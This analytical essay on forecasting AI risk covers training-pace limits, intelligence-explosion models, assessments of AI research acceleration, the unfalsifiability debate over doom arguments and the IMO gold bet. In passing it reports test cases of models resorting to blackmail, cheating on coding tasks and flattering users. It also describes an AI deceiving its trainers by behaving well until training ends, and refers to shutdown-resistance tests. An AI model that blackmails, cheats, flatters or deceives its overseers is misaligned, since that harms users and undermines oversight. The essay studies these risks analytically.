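| Lifland and colleagues, risk rule | Risk to human survival, for example to under 1% a month | How likely a catastrophe is |
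| Larsen and Dean | Compute for capability research, to 15% of the total | What each job on the company's chips was for |
| Pachocki | Training models past a set accuracy in predicting text | The model's score on a shared text |

The age rule is the easiest to apply because it needs no measure of capability, but this also means it does not specify which capability level it delays. The risk rule is based on what people care about, but auditors would have to estimate risk with methods that nobody has validated. Lifland and colleagues consider the risk rule the best regime in principle, though they concede that it would be hard to run competently.

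Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that Amodei's waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks, which in Lifland's model delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap would cause a delay of about a year. All three figures are only as reliable as the models behind them, which try to capture how AI speeds up AI research. Still, their ranking suggests that research compute matters more than the size of any single run, which is what the legal thresholds measure.

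Pachocki's measure deserves a closer look because it comes nearer to capability than compute does. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its log-perplexity on a text of $N$ tokens is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i\mid\text{earlier tokens})$$

and lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. With natural logarithms, this is about the uncertainty of a coin toss for each token.

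Better algorithms lower the score just as more compute does, so the threshold does not decay the way a compute threshold does. But it needs a common unit, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total of 175 nats of uncertainty. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 350, they score 0.70 and 0.50 nats per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

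Deliberate gaming is harder to remove. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any perplexity limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers could also keep improving models after pretraining, which the score doesn't measure, or save up better algorithms and use them all once the limit is lifted. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help.

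The date at which models reach Pachocki's range has become much harder to predict. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. OpenAI used the same held-out text throughout, so new tests cannot explain the change. However, that text comes from OpenAI's own code, and newer models might have trained on more code resembling it.

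Limits also have to cover models that the public never sees. Anthropic's curve ends with three internal models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("In a rare move, Anthropic publishes its loss curves and reveals three generations of powerful internal models"). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 in the company's own capability tests.

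### What a compute figure can rule out

Sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed would need 500 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, so nobody with 16 chips is secretly repeating a run of that size. Concluding that the owner cannot build a dangerous AI also requires knowing the least compute that would suffice, which nobody knows. Cotra's lifetime anchor is a reason for caution here. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a person reaches adult intelligence with about $10^{24}$ operations, which is also the cap in MIRI's draft. People start with brains that evolution shaped, and a training run has to make up for that, but the comparison gives no reason to think that general intelligence must take more compute than the cap allows. The cap would work only while training methods remain wasteful.

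A large compute figure also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A developer can use $10^{26}$ operations on a training run that fails, or on forecasting the weather. Two models trained with identical compute can also pursue different goals. A question such as "will anyone train a model with more than $10^{27}$ operations before 2028?" therefore wouldn't test the premises about flawed goals and resistance to shutdown. The advantage of using compute is that a company knows roughly how much it will need before training begins, while test scores are available only after the model exists.

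Forecasters can make better use of compute by predicting the minimum needed for a specific capability. One such forecast is that no model trained with less than $10^{25}$ operations before 2029 will complete at least half of a fixed list of month-long research projects. A single model could refute it, which would show regulators that their threshold was too high. The judge would need to know how much compute went into the model and into any larger model whose answers it learned from. Companies usually keep that secret for competitive reasons. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips and let an independent auditor check the totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

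## Unlimited self-improvement restated as returns to research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at every such task could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

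This claim is about the limits of both speed and ability. Good did not state how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale, the second improves on the first by 5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

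### Why building an equal is not enough

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, found a gap even earlier in the argument. Even if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine can build another equal to it, it doesn't follow that either machine could keep improving without end. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but Hall is confident that they will never create an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Programs designed to improve themselves, such as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, seemed to work well for a while and then stalled.

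Hall treats speed separately. A human-level program on hardware a thousand times faster could write a book in two or three hours, but it might only produce a lot of ordinary work. Perhaps a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would do just that, while one with an IQ of 140 would begin runaway self-improvement.

In the end Hall sided with Good. His argument, the best in the paper, is that individual people forget, age and die, but science as a whole seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn, and anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them. But scientific knowledge grew while the number of scientists was growing too. Whether a community of machines would speed up or slow down depends on how much more research each further advance requires.

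### Replacing "without limit" with a number

Economists who study innovation have long tried to measure this, and AI forecasters have borrowed their approach. They use a returns parameter, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Software efficiency, $S$, is how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. Cumulative research, $R$, is all the research on AI software so far. In suitable units,

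$$S=R^{\,r}$$

With $r=2$, doubling all past research makes the same chips four times as productive. With $r=0.5$, it makes them only 41% more productive.

While people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds at a rate proportional to $S$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=kS=kR^{\,r}$$

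If $r$ is not exactly 1, the time needed to raise cumulative research from $R_0$ to $\lambda R_0$ is

$$T=\int_{R_0}^{\lambda R_0}\frac{dR}{kR^{\,r}}=\frac{R_0^{\,1-r}}{k}\cdot\frac{\lambda^{1-r}-1}{1-r}$$

Doubling software efficiency requires $\lambda=2^{1/r}$. The next doubling starts from $\lambda R_0$ instead of $R_0$, which multiplies the time by $\lambda^{1-r}$. Each doubling therefore takes

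$$2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the one before. This comes to about 0.89 at $r=1.2$ and 1.19 at $r=0.8$. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | Second doubling | Time to 16-fold efficiency | Time to 4,096-fold efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 2.6 years | 18.5 years |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

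At $r=1.2$ the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 4.6 years. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic, because the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, and they note that in finite systems something usually slows it long before it reaches infinity. The equation includes no such slowdown, so a forecaster has to add a physical ceiling, and its height can matter more than $r$. If software can improve only 16-fold, it reaches that ceiling 11 months sooner at $r=1.2$ than at $r=0.8$.

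### Estimates of the returns parameter

Forecasters estimate $r$ from past human research. Researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden started from the higher figure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and settled on 1.2 after several adjustments. They allowed for an error of a factor of three in either direction, spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. This gives a 58% chance that $r$ is above 1, whereas Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

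The adjustments matter because the simple model leaves out two things. AI researchers may become more capable as well as more numerous, and they need computing power for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accordingly divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. One way to write this is to let labour grow as $S^q$ and let research effort grow as labour to the power $a$, with the number of chips fixed. Then

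$$\frac{dR}{dt}=kR^{\,qar}$$

and progress accelerates only if $qar>1$.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with $a = 0.55$. If better software only adds more copies of the same researcher, so that $q=1$, $r$ has to exceed 1.82. If useful labour quadruples with each doubling of efficiency, so that $q=2$, an $r$ of 0.91 is enough. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already allows for both effects, so it should be compared with 1.

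### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that an AI will seek power just because power is useful, also rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. That would require progress to keep accelerating through many doublings, and Thorstad argues that such a strong claim about growth needs equally strong evidence.

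One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Even so, these figures imply a high $r$. An 18-fold rise is 4.2 doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, so $r$ was about 5. (When yearly effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate.) Chips are not software, so this is not an estimate for AI research. But the fact that ideas get harder to find does not rule out an explosion, because each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, at every finite value of $r$, including those that produce an explosion.

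Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If every part of a process speeds up except one, that part soon limits the whole process, and in AI research it could be the supply of chips for experiments. The best evidence on this point comes from November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Davidson takes this to rule out the strongest bottleneck views, since extra labour has already raised the pace so much. A bottleneck could still appear later, which he had always thought more plausible. Some new methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, in which case software progress would stall without more chips.

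Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess programs' ratings. This is the weakest of the objections because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The self-improvement loop depends on how much research the better system can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

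Thorstad's strongest point is about duration. A claim about unlimited improvement needs $r$ to stay above 1 for dozens of doublings, and nobody has shown that it would. An argument about catastrophe may need much less. In the table above, software becomes 16 times as efficient in under three years at $r=0.8$, even though there is never an explosion.

### When AI takes over the research

The formula describes a world in which AI does the research, so forecasters need a milestone that marks when that world begins. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion in 2027, uses two. The first is the Automated Coder, which replaced an earlier milestone called the "superhuman coder". It is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the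 Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Both definitions depend on a choice that no company will have to make. A judge could only ask insiders what they would do, and insiders who own shares have a financial interest in the answer. The forecasts have also changed a lot.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
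|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | During 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026, all the forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

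Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the move in April partly to new data on time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. By August they preferred to extrapolate uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, they track uplift minus one, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling.

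The scenario has a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities the scenario had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the explosion would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. However, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's later November assessment implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. This speed-up is the relevant measure for an argument about feedback, even if progress is behind on most of the scenario's other measures, but a single assessment of one company is weak evidence for moving a forecast by more than a year.

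### Anthropic's thresholds and the bend in its index

Anthropic watches for the beginning of the loop as part of its safety policy. Under the version that applied when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic counts only acceleration that comes from AI, because hiring people or buying chips can also speed up a company but doesn't create a loop.

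Anthropic looks for acceleration using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built largely from internal tests. It fits one straight line to its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The steeper result is based on two models announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later, that slope would have been about a third lower.

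The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was close to the earlier trend. In its system card, Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview with the trend up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above, which is within the error bars. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, infers that Mythos was ahead because it is larger. That may be right, but Opus 4.7 is poor evidence on whether Mythos was speeding up research, because the two models were announced nine days apart and Mythos had little time to help build Opus 4.7.

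Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the bend. Its staff attributed the gains to human research, though the company kept the details secret. The models that might have helped were also earlier and weaker. Several discoveries by Mythos that were first reported as major turned out to be less significant when someone looked into them.

Anthropic's remaining reason depends on how much uplift speeds up progress. Technical staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold uplift would already multiply the pace by 1.75. If progress varies as a power of uplift, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of 0.19 and Greenblatt's an exponent of 0.40. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff were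 informally reporting an uplift of about 12 by November. That uplift would make progress 1.6 times as fast with the smaller exponent, well below Anthropic's threshold, and 2.7 times as fast with the larger one, well above it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The staff survey was small and its answers were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had not addressed the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

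Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk low, but judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An estimate of 1.97 hardly shows that the factor was below 2, because its error is far larger than 0.03. A better rule would have stated how confident the company had to be that the factor was below 2.

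METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the independent assessment that accompanied this review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

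Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change otherwise. In his view, the unreleased internal models rule that out and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. That is well above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had forecast for this year.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and AI's share falls below half once those chips are credited separately. Tadepalli's subtraction is right if the claim is that software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. But if the claim is that AI companies as a whole are speeding up because of AI, the extra chips are part of that process, so their contribution belongs in AI's share.

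In its stock-market filing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. The wording in force since July requires observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. AI only has to be a plausible cause of that progress.

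### TasteVal and the skill of choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI does one part of research, rather than surveying researchers about how much AI helps them. Jaffe and Sherburn call this part experimental taste: designing experiments on a given problem and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out on a single H100 chip, so the result doesn't depend on the model's programming skill. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks as the baseline.

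The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours on the chip to reach some result and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

The same runs also show how good each model's final result was, regardless of how much compute it used. By this measure there was no acceleration, as the score relative to the expert doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two findings are consistent if returns diminish within a run. For example, if each doubling of experimental compute adds 10% to the final score, a model that uses compute twice as well matches the expert in half the time but finishes only 10% ahead. A forecasting question about whether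 AI's research taste is "accelerating" could therefore resolve either way on these data, depending on the measure used.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its probability that improving taste alone would be enough for an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, with good reason. The trend covers less than a year, and its tasks are easy to check, give quick feedback, and leave out the choice of which problem to work on, where bad judgement can waste a year.

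Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to that choice. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model is scored on how often it picks the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Using researchers' opinions as the standard avoids waiting years to learn which project was worthwhile, but it can't show whether a model has better judgement than the researchers.

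### Which observations would count against an explosion

Missing a forecast date would not rule out an explosion. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the AI Futures Project's forecasters will have been wrong about when the loop starts, but $r$ could still be 1.2. Reaching the milestone would not show that an explosion will follow, either. Davidson separates the two conclusions for this reason. METR's assessment moved him strongly towards expecting early automation of research, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards.

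A doubled pace is also compatible with $r$ below 1. Under any positive $r$, a large one-off addition of labour speeds up research for a while, and then diminishing returns erode the gain. Cotra estimates that AI had to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine to double overall progress, and that after some months at the new pace the required multiple is nearer ten. Human staff are growing only at the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain that pace.

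This suggests a test that could begin now. Suppose AI does more and more of the research and the company keeps adding chips. If progress still stays at twice the old rate, the loop on its own is too weak to accelerate. If progress slows, the case against an explosion is even stronger. A capability index is the wrong measure of progress here, because rescaling it can make gradual acceleration appear or disappear. A better measure is the computing power needed to match a fixed older model, which has real units and is close to what $S$ means.

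The shape of the curve can also help show whether there is a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI fitted straight lines and hyperbolic curves to four measures of AI progress and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, which seems to have come from the arrival of reasoning models. However, a single successful invention can accelerate progress without a loop. A loop should keep accelerating progress after the invention has spread, with nothing new to explain each further acceleration.

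It would probably take several doublings of efficiency to tell whether $r$ is above or below 1. Suppose AI takes over the research and the first doubling takes six months. The second takes 5.3 months if $r$ is 1.2 and 7.1 months if it is 0.8, a difference of 1.8 months. Current estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixfold a year, which correspond to doubling times of 7.6 and 4.6 months. That 3-month uncertainty is larger than the difference a forecaster would need to detect. By the fourth doubling, the difference would be clear, because that doubling would take 4.2 months if $r$ is 1.2 and 10.1 months if it is 0.8. In the faster case, it would end 20 months after AI takes over the research, and the same chips would then do 16 times as much work.

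## Bets on maths medals and economic growth

Forecasters can begin measuring the returns to research as soon as AI does much of it. Some critics say the most pessimistic arguments about AI offer nothing comparable to measure until the disaster itself. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and wrote the essay in response to people who tell them their work will destroy the world.

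### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers who train AI by current methods cannot choose what it will end up wanting. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would love ice cream. They argue that training would likewise give an AI preferences nobody intended, and that once the AI was more powerful than humanity, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

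Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory supported by evidence from existing systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They write that a theory whose only testable predictions are about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable", and that its methods are closer to theology than to science. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this point.

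Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence. In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and ChatGPT began flattering its users after an update. They say this is just what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so a theory of human drives fits the evidence at least as well.

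A likelihood ratio makes this disagreement precise. It is how much more probable one view made an observation than a rival view did:

$$\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{view A})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{view B})}$$

If cheating is 60% likely under both theories, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing a model cheat is no reason to favour one theory over the other.

The same reasoning weakens one of the critics' own analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a chatbot's friendly behaviour shows little about its goals, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. A poisoner would bring cookies too, so the cookies are hardly evidence either way. People eat them because they know from long experience of co-workers that poisoners are rare. Nobody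 has comparable experience of superintelligences. Millions of people have used today's AI without trouble, but the two sides disagree about whether that record applies to much stronger systems.

The essay is also inconsistent, because it calls the theory untestable yet counts two observations against it: people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and language models turned out to be easier to make friendly than Yudkowsky had expected. If those observations count against the theory, it is testable. The more defensible complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares never wrote down in advance what would count against the theory, which leaves them free to reinterpret it afterwards.

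### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky has replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat an ordinary player, even though nobody can predict its moves. Nobody can predict exactly when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay either, but its chance of surviving for an hour is $2^{-60}$, about one in a billion billion.

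Both examples are sound, but the knowledge used to predict the outcome can also be used to predict some of what happens before it. The half-life that gives the one-hour forecast also implies that, of a million such atoms, about half will decay in the first minute. Stockfish's superiority is visible in thousands of earlier games. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell people where to look for it next week, even without knowing its colour. So it is reasonable to ask pessimists for predictions that follow from their theory of how training shapes goals, but not for predictions about things the theory doesn't cover, such as the date of the next model.

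The reply works better for modest claims. Leonardo da Vinci didn't need to know how an aeroplane would work to infer from birds that flight was possible. People can similarly infer from the human brain that very intelligent machines are possible, and from human history that such machines might be dangerous. These inferences are a good reason for caution, but they can't justify a probability of doom above 80%.

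In the forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader objects that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic. A person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, for example by behaving well until training ends. If current models cannot work this out, their good behaviour is weak evidence about later models that can. This reply is better than the one about endpoints because it specifies a level of capability. Evaluators could count only the models that can work out how to deceive their trainers, as with the test of shutdown resistance, though a model that deceives well leaves few signs.

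### Whether falsifiability is relative to a rival

Other defenders argue that a theory can't be unfalsifiable on its own, because an observation can only test it against another theory where the two disagree. Many people once thought that human-level AI would not arrive in their lifetimes, or that it would remain a collection of separate tools. The pessimists took a risk by predicting otherwise, and have done well by comparison. But an optimist may expect the same powerful, general agents as the pessimist, with a better outcome. The likelihood ratio between these two views is 1 for everything that happens before that outcome, so neither is more testable than the other.

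Critics answer that, in the ordinary sense of the word, a claim can be unfalsifiable even though its negation is falsifiable. No amount of waiting can refute "Jesus will come again" if no date is attached, but "Jesus will not come again" could be refuted tomorrow. Limit claims have the first form because they are existential statements. The critics add that a theory compatible with everything its rivals predict, and with other outcomes too, is harder to refute than they are.

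Likelihood ratios can handle most of this. Suppose a believer gives the Second Coming a 1% chance each year and a sceptic gives it none. A century without it has a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, on the believer's view and 100% on the sceptic's, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of 2.7. A vague forecast also loses support when a more confident one proves right. If a pessimist gives a 50% chance that next year's models will accept being shut down, and an optimist gives 90%, then models that accept it favour the optimist by a factor of 1.8. But the pessimist has to state a number before anyone can calculate this ratio.

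Probability theory also gives critics a way to ask for one. For any hypothesis $H$ and possible observation $E$,

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid\text{not }E)$$

Someone who is 60% sure of doom, and would become 70% sure after seeing a result they give a 50% chance, must drop to 50% if the result doesn't appear. If a pessimist became more confident because of what recent models did, different behaviour should have made them less confident, and they ought to be able to describe that behaviour. This doesn't apply to someone who became more confident by thinking of new arguments.

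### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to transform the world more gradually, looked for a nearer-term question on which their forecasts differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of the bet, which staked credibility instead of money. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

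| Outcome | Probability for Christiano | Probability for Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Evidence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 in Yudkowsky's favour | 1 |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 in Christiano's favour | 0.13 |

An onlooker who trusted the two men equally beforehand would afterwards place 67% of their trust in Yudkowsky if an AI won gold, or 52% in Christiano if none did. A single bet like this gives little evidence about which forecaster is more accurate. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of one of them would take, on average, about 87 independent bets at these probabilities if Yudkowsky's were right, and about 106 if Christiano's were.

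Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they compare two probabilities and not the theories behind them. Neither man had studied the question for long. One commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's standing by a factor of only 1.05 for a win, not 2, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Winning also didn't require a good forecast. Another commenter, who had no detailed reasons, gave gold a 30% chance and so beat Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.9 and Christiano by a factor of 3.75.

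### How the bet came out

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the minimum for a gold medal. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the president of the IMO confirmed Google's score, while three former medallists graded the proofs from OpenAI's model. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

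The bet grew out of the IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules required developers to make their AI open source before the first day of the contest. Under that rule, the answer would have been no, because neither of the winning models was public. Yudkowsky noticed the rule during the original exchange and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". He said his 16% was for the technical capability.

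The deadline was also ambiguous. Yudkowsky had mentioned the end of 2025, but Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest. On the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader argued that a later model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Christiano ruled this out, explaining on Manifold that his prediction had been about the stricter version. The market was to resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a comment below Christiano's original post, the market resolved yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

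A year later, after the period the bet covered, AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their AI on that year's contest problems.

### What the gold medal was evidence for

Christiano had been more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problem. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve it in any of the four years, and none did. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for this, so Christiano got no credit for his prediction. Christiano had raised his probability for gold to 8% because AI would have four attempts and one year's problems might suit a machine. A former silver medallist warned in the same discussion that a specialised program might score 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the sixth problem. The 2025 systems were general language models, but they also scored 35 without solving the sixth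 problem.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) confirms that the 2025 exam was unusual. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates problems for difficulty on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. The five problems that the models solved had ratings between 5 and 25, and the sixth was a 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. AI had already solved harder individual problems. Google's specialised AlphaProof system solved a 40 in 2024, and Google's Deep Think model solved a 30 from a US contest in May 2025. The medal therefore showed that AI's ability lay between 25 and 50, which Epoch AI already knew. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI, since they had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

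The mathematician Terence Tao raised a different doubt, noting that a team of students would do much better at the olympiad if they had several days, worked together, submitted only their best attempt, or could withdraw without anyone knowing. He therefore declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. Such conditions matter a great deal for comparing models with one another or with students, but less for judging what AI can do, because anyone who uses an AI can also run many copies and keep the best answer.

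Christiano had written that after a gold medal he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a hard takeoff is a very fast one. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. The second change is the only part of the bet that bears on the argument for catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a stage in which, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, so people can find and correct faults. A hard takeoff would leave little time for that.

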